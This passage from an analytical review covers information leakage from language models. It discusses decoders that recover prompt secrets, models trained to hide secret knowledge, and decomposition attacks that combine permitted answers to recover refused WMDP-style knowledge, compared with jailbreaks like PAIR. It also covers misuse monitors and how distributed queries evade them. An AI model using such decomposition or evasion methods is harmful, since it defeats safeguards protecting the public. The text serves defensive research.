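A single detection of this kind is weak evidence. The decoder reported 64% of present facts and 32% of absent ones, so each report only doubles the odds that the fact is present. An adversary who thought a fact 10% likely would raise that to 18%. At a stricter setting, the decoder reported 14% of present facts and only 2.4% of absent ones, so a report would raise the adversary's estimate from 10% to 39%.

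The test also covers only one model and one profile, and the decoder checks for facts that somebody has already thought of. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many facts in CIMemories make sense only alongside others from the same profile. A random selection may therefore give the model an odder prompt than a real user's history would. The test makes it likely that stored facts influence answers in ways a judge of the text misses, but it doesn't show how much a stranger could learn about a real user.

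In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues manipulated assistants built on Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro and recovered complete Social Security numbers in many trials. These results show what an active attack can do, but they are not evidence about ordinary answers.

### Models trained to hide what they know

A model can also learn a secret in training. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, and the third adapted its advice to the user's gender, which its training examples implied but never stated.

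A smaller model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess the secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the basic version of the test it saw a single exchange. Replies to ordinary questions could be enough for it to guess correctly, as expected when a model gives hints. Refusals to answer direct questions contained no information about the secret.

The researchers then let the auditor use techniques that manipulated the conversation. These led it to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but worked much less well for the secret word. Information from the model's internal calculations also helped, though less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret. Unlike a helpful answer that uses the secret, such a refusal would be safe for the same reason as a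 simulatable one.

These models leaked their secrets partly because the researchers had trained them to act on them, so the experiment can't show how often commercial models leak theirs. It does show that a model's denial is poor evidence that the information doesn't affect its other answers. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who could have asked more questions might not have needed their techniques.

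### Evidence from other studies

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the number or story tests on newer models. The closest independent support comes from *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, which also uses harmless queries to recover information from a hidden prompt. It relies on a weaker model as a stand-in for the target and reports success rates of up to 80% on models that process both images and text.

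In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite the number tests but measure how often assistants with long-term memory disclose sensitive facts during unrelated tasks. They gave the assistants 288 invented histories, each of which implied a sensitive fact that no single conversation contained. In 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system, the assistant stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts. A reader could find these disclosures in the text without a decoder.

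## Can permitted answers add up to a refused one?

Testers can easily swap one secret in a prompt for another and see whether the responses change. Developers also train models to refuse requests for general knowledge that could help someone cause harm, such as how to make a weapon. A model learns this knowledge from many texts during training, so a tester can't simply swap it out. The tester can instead measure how much an adversary learns from the responses the model does give.

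### Why checking each response is not enough

Suppose a publisher's assistant may discuss a detective novel but must not reveal which of four suspects is the murderer. In separate conversations, an adversary learns that on the night of the murder the cook was in hospital, the gardener was abroad and the nephew was in prison. The adversary can now identify the murderer by elimination, although no response named the fourth suspect as the murderer.

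A filter that checked each response separately would find only harmless details. It could block every alibi, but then a student writing an essay about the hospital chapter would get a refusal too. The student and the adversary receive the same sentence about the cook. That sentence completes the solution only for someone who already has the other two alibis, and it doesn't show who has them.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make this argument about language models in general. They describe a filter as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal, so each individual response is guaranteed to be permitted. But a forbidden text consists of parts and a way of fitting them together, and if an adversary obtains the parts in separate conversations, the filter never checks them all at once. They note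 that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots can together poison somebody through actions that each seem innocent.

The argument applies even to a filter that permits only two responses, "yes" and "no". If an adversary could make the model's choice between them depend on the refused text, each response would reveal one bit of that text. The adversary would need 16,000 queries to extract a page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each. Only a filter that permitted a single response would reveal nothing, but it would also make the model useless.

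Glukhov and colleagues concede that this worst case needs a model that follows instructions more reliably than models did in 2023, and a system that doesn't block the instructions themselves. In less extreme cases, the adversary has to know how the parts fit together. A model may print every letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows a forbidden text can put the letters in the right order. The 2023 paper gives good reason to think that checking single responses can't guarantee safety, but it contains no experiment and doesn't show how much an ordinary adversary would gain by combining responses.

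### Scoring what an adversary learns

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that gain. They distinguish security adversaries from inferential adversaries. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden response, so a tester can judge success from the response itself. An inferential adversary wants to know the forbidden answer, whether or not any response contains it. Someone who subtracts one database count from another is an inferential adversary. To tell whether such an adversary has succeeded, a tester has to examine what the adversary believes.

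Their measure, which they call impermissible information leakage, is the leakage score defined earlier: the adversary's final belief in the correct answer, times the logarithm of the final belief divided by the initial one. An adversary who considers the four suspects equally likely starts with a belief of 0.25 in the true murderer. If the responses raise this to 0.9, the score in natural logarithms is

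0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25) ≈ 1.15

Complete certainty would score 1.39.

Counting correct answers would be simpler but would miss changes in confidence. An adversary whose belief in the right suspect rises from 0.4 to 0.95 may have named that suspect both times. The ratio of the two beliefs captures such changes, but it is also high when a large relative rise leaves the correct answer very unlikely, so the score includes the final belief as a factor.

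The score counts only belief in forbidden answers. If the responses convince the adversary that the wrong suspect committed the murder, the adversary's beliefs have changed a great deal, but the murderer's name has not leaked.

### A weaker model consults a stronger one

The adversary in the experiment was a small language model, and its belief was the probability it assigned to an option in a multiple-choice question. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public collection meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge. In the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues used 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions, all of which a safety filter had classified as unsafe. They recorded the small model's belief in the correct option, let it send up to six queries to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then recorded its belief again. Filters checked both the queries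 and the responses. The researchers ran the test five times per question and left out questions that the small model was already almost sure about.

For comparison, they had the same weaker models use PAIR, an automated jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse, and PAIR does this by repeatedly rewording the request. The table gives the average scores with their standard errors:

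| Subject | Weaker model | Separate queries | PAIR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.0342 |
| Biology | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Chemistry | Mistral 7B | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

A score of 0.95 corresponds to a rise in belief from 25% to about 81%, and a score of 0.38 to a rise from 25% to about 52%.

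The p-values come from t-tests comparing the two methods. Each is the probability of a difference at least this large if both methods leaked the same amount. Mistral's chemistry result (p = 0.317) is compatible with no difference. Its biology result (p = 0.0342) is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but above the 0.0125 that the simplest correction for four comparisons would require. Both Llama results meet the stricter threshold. Of the two weaker models, the evidence that separate queries leak more than this jailbreak is therefore good for Llama and modest for Mistral.

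The filters also flagged the separate queries less often. With Mistral, they raised an average of 0.34 flags per attempt in biology and 0.30 in chemistry, compared with 1.15 and 2.07 for PAIR. This fits the argument that any one exchange contains little for a filter to flag.

The peer-reviewed version, presented by Glukhov and colleagues in 2025, used 744 questions, including 335 on computer security. It tested four stronger models and three weaker ones, and separate queries again scored higher on average than PAIR. On one biology question, the probability the weaker model assigned to the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5% with separate queries, which scores 2.25, and to 80% with PAIR. A few changes this large can raise the average considerably.

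The method worked less well in chemistry than in biology. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this may be because more of the chemistry questions ask for a single fact that cannot be worked out from other facts. Combining permitted answers may not reveal such a fact.

### A positive score without any learning

All four averages for separate queries are more than four standard errors above zero, but an adversary can score above zero without learning anything. Suppose a reader of the detective novel gives each suspect a 25% chance of being guilty, then picks one at random and becomes certain that person did it. One time in four, the reader is right and scores 1.39. The other three times, the score is zero because the reader's final belief that the true murderer is guilty is zero. The average is about 0.35, close to Llama's 0.38 for chemistry and higher than three of the four scores for PAIR.

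This happens because a correct change of mind raises the score far more than a wrong one lowers it. From a starting belief of 25%, the highest possible score is 1.39 and the lowest is −0.09. Any procedure that makes a model more confident can therefore raise the average, even if the confidence is unjustified. The weaker models were probably less erratic than this reader, and they did not start with equal beliefs in all the options, so one can't simply subtract 0.35 from their scores, but the scores still need a better baseline than zero.

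The published version also reports how often an initially wrong answer became right. This measure has a similar problem. A model that guessed again at random among four options would correct a quarter of its wrong answers. The measure also ignores right answers that became wrong.

### The stronger model's knowledge or the weaker model's reasoning?

A weaker model that consults a stronger one writes the queries, condenses the responses and reviews them itself before choosing an option. Language models often do better when they work through a problem in steps, so some of the gain could come from this extra reasoning.

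A simple control would be to have the weaker model answer its own queries and then continue as before. Any gain could not be due to the stronger model. Neither version of the 2024 paper includes this control, although both compare the weaker model's beliefs before and after the whole procedure.

The published version provides indirect evidence on this question. Glukhov and colleagues applied unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama 3.1 70B. The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 44% on WMDP's biology questions, but only from 82% to 76% on a broad test of general knowledge. Yet separate queries to the altered model remained effective.

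The researchers present this as evidence that the method can overcome stronger defences. That is plausible if unlearning removed the answers to the test questions but left the harmless facts from which those answers follow. But the gain would also persist after unlearning if it came mainly from the weaker model's own reasoning, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Glukhov and colleagues mention that a weaker model sometimes asked the forbidden question again in slightly different words, which they list as a failure of the method. But if the filters missed such a query and the stronger model answered it, the weaker model could score highly without combining answers. The leak would then be an ordinary filtering error, which a better filter could correct.

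### A later test with the missing control

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) ran the control in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and tested newer models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5. They also criticise the earlier choice of questions. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions when asked directly, so an adversary would have had no reason to ask them indirectly. Glukhov and colleagues did select questions that separate filters would block, but they acknowledge that experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous.

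Brown and colleagues therefore generated new questions from the WMDP ones and kept those that weaker models usually got wrong and that Claude Sonnet refused. Several other large models also had to agree on the answer. About 1% of the generated questions passed, which left 50 in biology. The measure is simpler than the 2024 score:

gain = share answered correctly with the stronger model − share that the weaker model answers correctly alone

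The weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could send up to 12 queries per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Refusals count as wrong, so a model that refuses often can score below the 25% expected from guessing. The third column gives the best result from four jailbreak methods, and the last gives the result from the researchers' improved version of separate queries.

| Stronger model | Asked directly (%) | Best jailbreak (%) | Separate queries (%) |
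|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 71 | 74 |
| o3-mini | 78 | 86 | 81 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 51 |

In the control, Qwen followed the same procedure but answered its own queries. It got 28% to 33% of the questions right, depending on the number of queries. With GPT-5 answering the queries, it got 51% right, so GPT-5's responses added about 20 percentage points. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the separate queries.

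The control also removes a bias in how the questions were chosen. The researchers had kept questions that weaker models answered wrongly in at least four of five attempts. Qwen may have failed some of these by chance and would have done better on another attempt without any help. That improvement would appear in the control too, so it can't explain the difference between 51% and roughly 30%.

The highest percentages in the last column are the least informative about combining answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most of the original questions correctly when asked directly, so an adversary didn't need to combine anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 provide better evidence because they refused nearly all of those questions. Separate queries did much better than the best jailbreak with GPT-5, but no better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-5 result suggests that stronger resistance to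 jailbreaks doesn't bring equal resistance to separate queries. But this is a single model, and some future model might refuse more of the separate queries as well.

Brown and colleagues offer another argument against the extra-reasoning explanation. When a stronger model was willing to answer a question, sending it separate queries gave worse results than asking it directly, so the procedure isn't a generally better way to use a strong model. This result is weaker evidence than the control, however, because it doesn't test what the weaker model can do alone.

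The test has only 50 questions, so percentages near 50% have a standard error of about 7 points from question selection, and small differences between methods mean little. The answer key is based on agreement between models and was not confirmed by experts. If large models share a misconception, GPT-5 may share it too, and the adversary would get credit for learning something false. The researchers also wrote 15 questions on cybersecurity. Gains on these were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

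### What could the adversary do already?

The gain depends on the weaker model as much as on the stronger one. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with several much larger open-weight models, which people can download and run without a provider's filters. With GPT-5's help, Qwen2.5-72B's share of correct answers rose from 68% to 78%, while Qwen3-235B's stayed at 73%. The uncertainty of about 6 points means Qwen3-235B could still have had a small gain or loss.

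Llama 3.1 405B improved far more, from 34% to 71%, but it had refused many of the questions when asked directly. Some of its gain may have come from knowledge it already had but did not use. The self-answering control covers only the small Qwen model, so extra reasoning could also explain part of the larger models' improvement.

A refusal protects information only if the adversary has no other good source for it. If an open-weight model can already answer a question, an adversary gains little from a commercial model's permitted answers, however many they collect. The gain could still be large for harder questions, where the commercial model is clearly better.

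### From test answers to real harm

A multiple-choice question helps the adversary considerably, because the correct answer is already among the four options. Someone pursuing a harmful project would have to find out which questions matter, and would need a way to recognise wrong answers, as well as materials and practical skill. A higher score on these tests is evidence that responses convey refused knowledge, but it doesn't show how much closer anyone has come to causing harm.

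Brown and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. This seems reasonable for background knowledge but much less so for laboratory work. Giving people the same task with and without a model would measure more directly how much the model helps them.

People may also misuse a model without obtaining any fact it would refuse to provide. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They requested material such as cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. The responses helped them commit fraud but, even combined, did not imply an answer the model would have refused to give. A score based on belief in one correct answer would miss such cases.

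Someone could also use public sources instead of a model's permitted answers. Brown and colleagues say that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards are enough to solve most existing safety tests. However, the chart they cite compares language models and includes no searches, and the 2024 experiments didn't test a search engine either. A direct comparison would give the weaker model the same questions and number of queries, but send the queries to a search engine instead of a stronger model. If the weaker model did equally well, the stronger model's responses would have given it little that it couldn't easily have looked up.

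## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy limits what any series of queries can reveal about one record in a database. Glukhov and colleagues sought a comparable guarantee for language models by proposing a limit on how much an adversary can expect to learn about a forbidden answer. Other defences protect a value in the prompt or look for suspicious combinations of queries.

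### A limit on total leakage

A censorship mechanism stands between a model and its users and changes the probabilities of the responses they receive. It is an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the expected leakage over *k* queries below a limit ε. Expected leakage is the leakage score defined earlier, averaged over everything the adversary might receive:

expected leakage = sum over all possible responses of P(responses) × *p′* × log(*p′* / *p*)

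The limit must hold for any *k* queries the adversary sends, and for every adversary on a list the provider draws up. The list describes each adversary by its initial beliefs.

Glukhov and colleagues construct a simple mechanism of this kind from a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. For each query, it returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. The choice doesn't depend on the answer, so an empty reply reveals nothing, like a simulatable refusal. The provider sets

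*t* = (allowance per query) / (the most that one answer can leak)

or *t* = 1 if the result is larger than 1. Suppose the total allowance is 0.5 over ten queries, which leaves 0.05 for each. If one answer can leak 0.5, then *t* is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and honest users lose nine answers in ten. If the provider wants the same total to last for 100 queries, they lose 99 in 100.

This limit is an average, so it protects less than it may seem to. An adversary who sends the same query ten times has a 65% chance of receiving the full answer at least once.

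Dividing the allowance equally between queries is also safe only under certain conditions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if ε is the limit for one query, then

total leakage ≤ *k* × ε + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much each response has in common with the earlier ones once the forbidden answer is known. It is zero if the responses are independent given that answer.

The dependence term is far from zero for the two lupus counts. Suppose the employer considers 1,000 values of the earlier count equally likely and gives the newcomer a 50% chance of being ill. Either count alone reveals almost nothing about the newcomer, so a mechanism that allows a leak of 0.05 per query would return both counts exactly. Together they reveal the diagnosis, a leak of ln 2, or 0.69. The theorem still holds, because anyone who knows the diagnosis can calculate one count from the other,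 which makes the dependence term ln 1,000, or 6.9. But the resulting limit of about 7 is no help, because the employer can learn at most 0.69 about the diagnosis.

The provider could add to its list an adversary who already knows the earlier count. The later count alone would then leak 0.69, and *t* would have to fall to about 7% for every query.

### Finding the worst case

To set *t*, the provider must know the most that one answer can leak. It would have to consider every text a user might send and every set of beliefs on its list. Checking combinations directly is even harder, since 1,000 candidate queries form about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Testing attacks gives only a lower bound on the maximum leak. If the provider estimated the maximum at 0.5 but missed a query that could leak 1, the average leak from ten queries could reach 1, twice the allowance. Glukhov and colleagues tested attacks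 but not this mechanism, so the case for it depends on the proof and its assumptions.

The cost to honest users is easier to calculate. If empty replies are worthless to them, they keep exactly the fraction *t* of the model's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit for every mechanism that keeps the leakage from one query below ε. An honest user can learn at most

ε + *U* + *R*

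about their own question. *U* is how uncertain they would remain if they knew the forbidden answer, and *R* is what the response reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. If there are several forbidden questions, the one that gives the lowest total sets the limit.

In the detective novel, the four suspects are equally likely. A reader who wants to know who the murderer is asks the forbidden question itself, so *U* is zero and the reader can learn at most ε, apart from anything that makes them surer of a wrong suspect. A student may instead want to know which of four towns the hospital is in. If the murderer's name gives no clue to the town, *U* is 1.39, the student's entire uncertainty, and the theorem does not imply any loss.

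### Making responses independent of the secret

When the secret is a value in the prompt, a developer can try to make each response equally likely whatever that value is. For a small, known set of values, Fairoze and colleagues suggest making the model produce each value equally often, so that the protected one doesn't stand out.

A filter that deleted every occurrence of the protected value would undo this, because that value would be the only one missing from a long enough list.

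Uniform numbers would not be enough if other features of the text still varied with the secret, as they did when decoders found one-digit secrets in responses without digits. The most revealing feature was the meaning of the text for Claude Opus 4.6, response length for GPT-5.4 and the frequency of each digit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer would therefore have to even out wording, length and format too. Fairoze and colleagues did not test such training or simpler measures, such as making all responses equally long.

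Free-text secrets are much harder to protect in this way. A remark about sunlight, sore joints or a hospital appointment could hint at lupus, and nobody can list every such sentence, so the developer doesn't know which probabilities to make equal. Training on many different secrets might teach a model to ignore whatever it has to protect, but Fairoze and colleagues say this needs further research. Making answers completely independent of the secret would also defeat the purpose of many assistants, since customers with lupus, for example, need different health advice from customers with asthma.

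Most developers rely on a written instruction instead, but a more forceful one can make the model avoid the secret more noticeably, as it did with Opus and GPT-5.4. Fairoze and colleagues expect less of this leakage from a general instruction to be discreet, because it gives the model no particular value to avoid. But a vaguer instruction may also make the model more likely to state the value when asked, so a developer who softens the wording should test for both kinds of leakage.

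### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

A model can't leak a value that it never receives. An insurer's assistant that books appointments needs a customer's free times but not her diagnosis. The insurer could keep the diagnosis in a separate database and have ordinary software release it only when a task justifies it. Until the software releases it, the diagnosis has no effect on the model's responses, however skilled the adversary is. This guarantee requires no special training and no estimate of the worst case.

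It does assume that nothing else in the prompt implies the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues tested assistants with long-term memory and found that a model can piece together a sensitive fact that no single conversation contained. The software must also apply its access rules before the system searches or ranks any records. In the memory system described earlier, hidden records affected the order of the permitted ones until the developers fixed this.

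Leaving a secret in the prompt among a lot of harmless text is a poor substitute. Fairoze and colleagues put a random nine-digit Social Security number in an assistant's notes and varied the length of the notes. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received about 350 direct requests for the number and never revealed it. But an active attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini.

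| Length of notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 35 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Longer notes seem to have protected Opus somewhat, but not Gemini. If a separate tool had held the number and entered it only into approved forms, the number would not have been in the prompt for the attack to extract. The experiment didn't include such a tool, so this conclusion follows from the design, not a measurement.

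The tool's responses can also leak information. Suppose it never reveals a four-digit PIN but confirms whether a guess is correct. An adversary who could make the assistant try all 10,000 possibilities would find the PIN, but a limit of three attempts would reduce the chance of success to 0.03%. The tool's refusals also must not depend on what is on file.

The main drawback is that the assistant can't use information for purposes nobody anticipated. It won't detect that a new medicine is unsuitable for someone with lupus unless a developer has authorised that check. Once the model receives the diagnosis, the protection ends for the rest of that conversation. A cautious system would therefore run the check in a separate conversation and return only the result, although even "unsuitable" would be a clue to the diagnosis.

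### Judging queries together

Developers can't move the general knowledge a model learned in training into a separate tool, but they can monitor whether a series of queries is harmful when taken together. This resembles database auditing, but it relies on guesses about what a user is trying to do rather than a calculation of what a set of sums discloses.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on conversations with AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. The test included 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks split similarly. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations, most configurations caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful tasks.

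That is a good detection rate, but a 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 95% of those, only about 1% of its alarms would be justified.

The alarms also often came too early. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. One monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful tasks but only 17% at the right time. The best-timed monitor, which extracts relevant quotations in one step and judges them in another, caught 50% at the right time. Many early alarms concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

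In another test, the conversations were the same up to the agent's first harmful step, but the agent refused to take it. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, depending on the monitoring model, with a few exceptions. An operator may want to know about such users, but stopping the conversation prevents no further harm once the agent has refused. A single language model wrote all the agents' responses in these tests, so the rates may differ with real users.

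### Comparing queries from different accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't detect a task spread over several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

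The researchers mixed harmful cybersecurity tasks with harmless conversations and compared their monitor with a standard one:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmful tasks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
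| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

A task counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even a late one. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that refuses 1.47% of the harmless ones refuses about 400 out of 27,200. To catch 85% of the tasks, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard one had to refuse 9%. The extra comparison added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

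These improvements are useful, but Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem. Its advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a large commercial service might have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *TwinGate* for a service that knows nothing about who sends each request. They trained one program to recognise requests that serve the same harmful aim even when their topics differ. A second program, which they left unchanged, is meant to stop the system from flagging people who merely share an interest. They report that TwinGate detected over 76% of harmful aims with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. That rate is lower than the 1.47% above, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 1.47% refers to whole conversations. If each conversation contained ten requests, each with an independent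 0.2% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of conversations would have at least one.

The results also depend on which harmless requests a test includes. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 11,393 harmless requests for the same software functionality that the harmful tasks needed. A defence could block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten policies tested, including an adaptation of TwinGate, stopped the misuse within those limits when the service could not link the accounts involved.

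Sun and colleagues also prove that analysing the requests alone cannot remove this difficulty, because three requests from three accounts look the same whether they come from three strangers or from a group that will combine the answers. A service would need either other evidence, such as reliable proof of identity, or control over how people use the answers.

Stronger identity checks reduce both access and privacy. Someone asking about an embarrassing illness may have good reason to stay anonymous. A monitor that works across accounts must also store people's queries, and may read one customer's conversation because a stranger asked something similar. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users' interactions. The stored queries are themselves sensitive, and a refusal that depends on them may reveal what other people asked, as happened with the image classifiers described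 earlier.

### Private prompting and retrieval

Differential privacy can also protect records in a prompt. Suppose a clinic uses past letters from patients as examples to help a model sort new letters into urgent and routine. It divides the examples into ten groups, asks the model once with each group, and counts the votes for "urgent". Each past letter is in only one group, so it can change the count by at most 1. The clinic adds Laplace noise to the count and treats the new letter as urgent if the result is above 5.

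If eight groups vote "urgent", the noise has to lower the count by at least 3 to reverse the decision. The probability of this is

½ × *e*^(−3ε)

With a privacy loss of ε = 1, the noise reverses 2.5% of such decisions, and with ε = 0.1 it reverses 37%. The clinic could reduce the 37% to 2.5% by using 100 groups, if 80 of them voted "urgent", but it would then need 100 model calls per letter and enough examples to fill the groups.

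Whole sentences require many more groups, because every word uses up part of the privacy budget. If a reply of 200 words has a total budget of 1, each word may use only 0.005. Even if every word were a choice between two options and 80% of the groups agreed on it, the clinic would need about 2,000 groups to keep the error rate at 2.5% per word. The less strict variant of differential privacy mentioned earlier would reduce this number. These calculations assume an idealised vote, and the real number depends on how often the groups agree. Choi and colleagues' audits suggest that such methods can leak less than their formal guarantees allow, so a looser budget might be acceptable in practice.

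Private retrieval, in which an assistant looks up documents under the same guarantee, has a limit that more computing power cannot remove. Suppose only one patient's file contains the answer to a question, and the assistant would guess correctly 1% of the time without it. By definition, differential privacy limits its chance of answering correctly with the file to at most *e*^ε times that, which is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. Private retrieval therefore suits questions that many files help to answer, such as which side effects patients often report. If a doctor needs a fact from one patient's file, access control is the better protection.

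### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. This is clearly true of their randomised mechanism whenever *t* is below 1, because it withholds answers regardless of who is asking or why. Their more general theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it only sets an upper limit on what an honest user can learn. That limit can exceed what the user wants to know, as it did for the student who asked about the town. But even when the limit is high, the theorem doesn't prove that any practical mechanism can reach it.

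Fairoze and colleagues also see a fundamental tension, because an assistant needs private information to be useful and the information in its prompt can influence everything it writes. This argument is persuasive for a diagnosis that should shape the assistant's advice, but less so for a PIN, which a payment tool can use without putting it in the prompt.

Defining the protected information more narrowly can reduce the loss of useful answers, but not always by much. A publisher that protects only the murderer's name can let its assistant discuss the novel's style and setting freely. But it still has to restrict answers about the three alibis, which hinders the student writing about the hospital chapter. This trade-off seems unavoidable when honest users and adversaries need the same answers, unless the provider can tell the users apart some other way. Sun and colleagues chose their harmless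 requests to create this overlap, so their results show how serious the trade-off can be but not how common it is.
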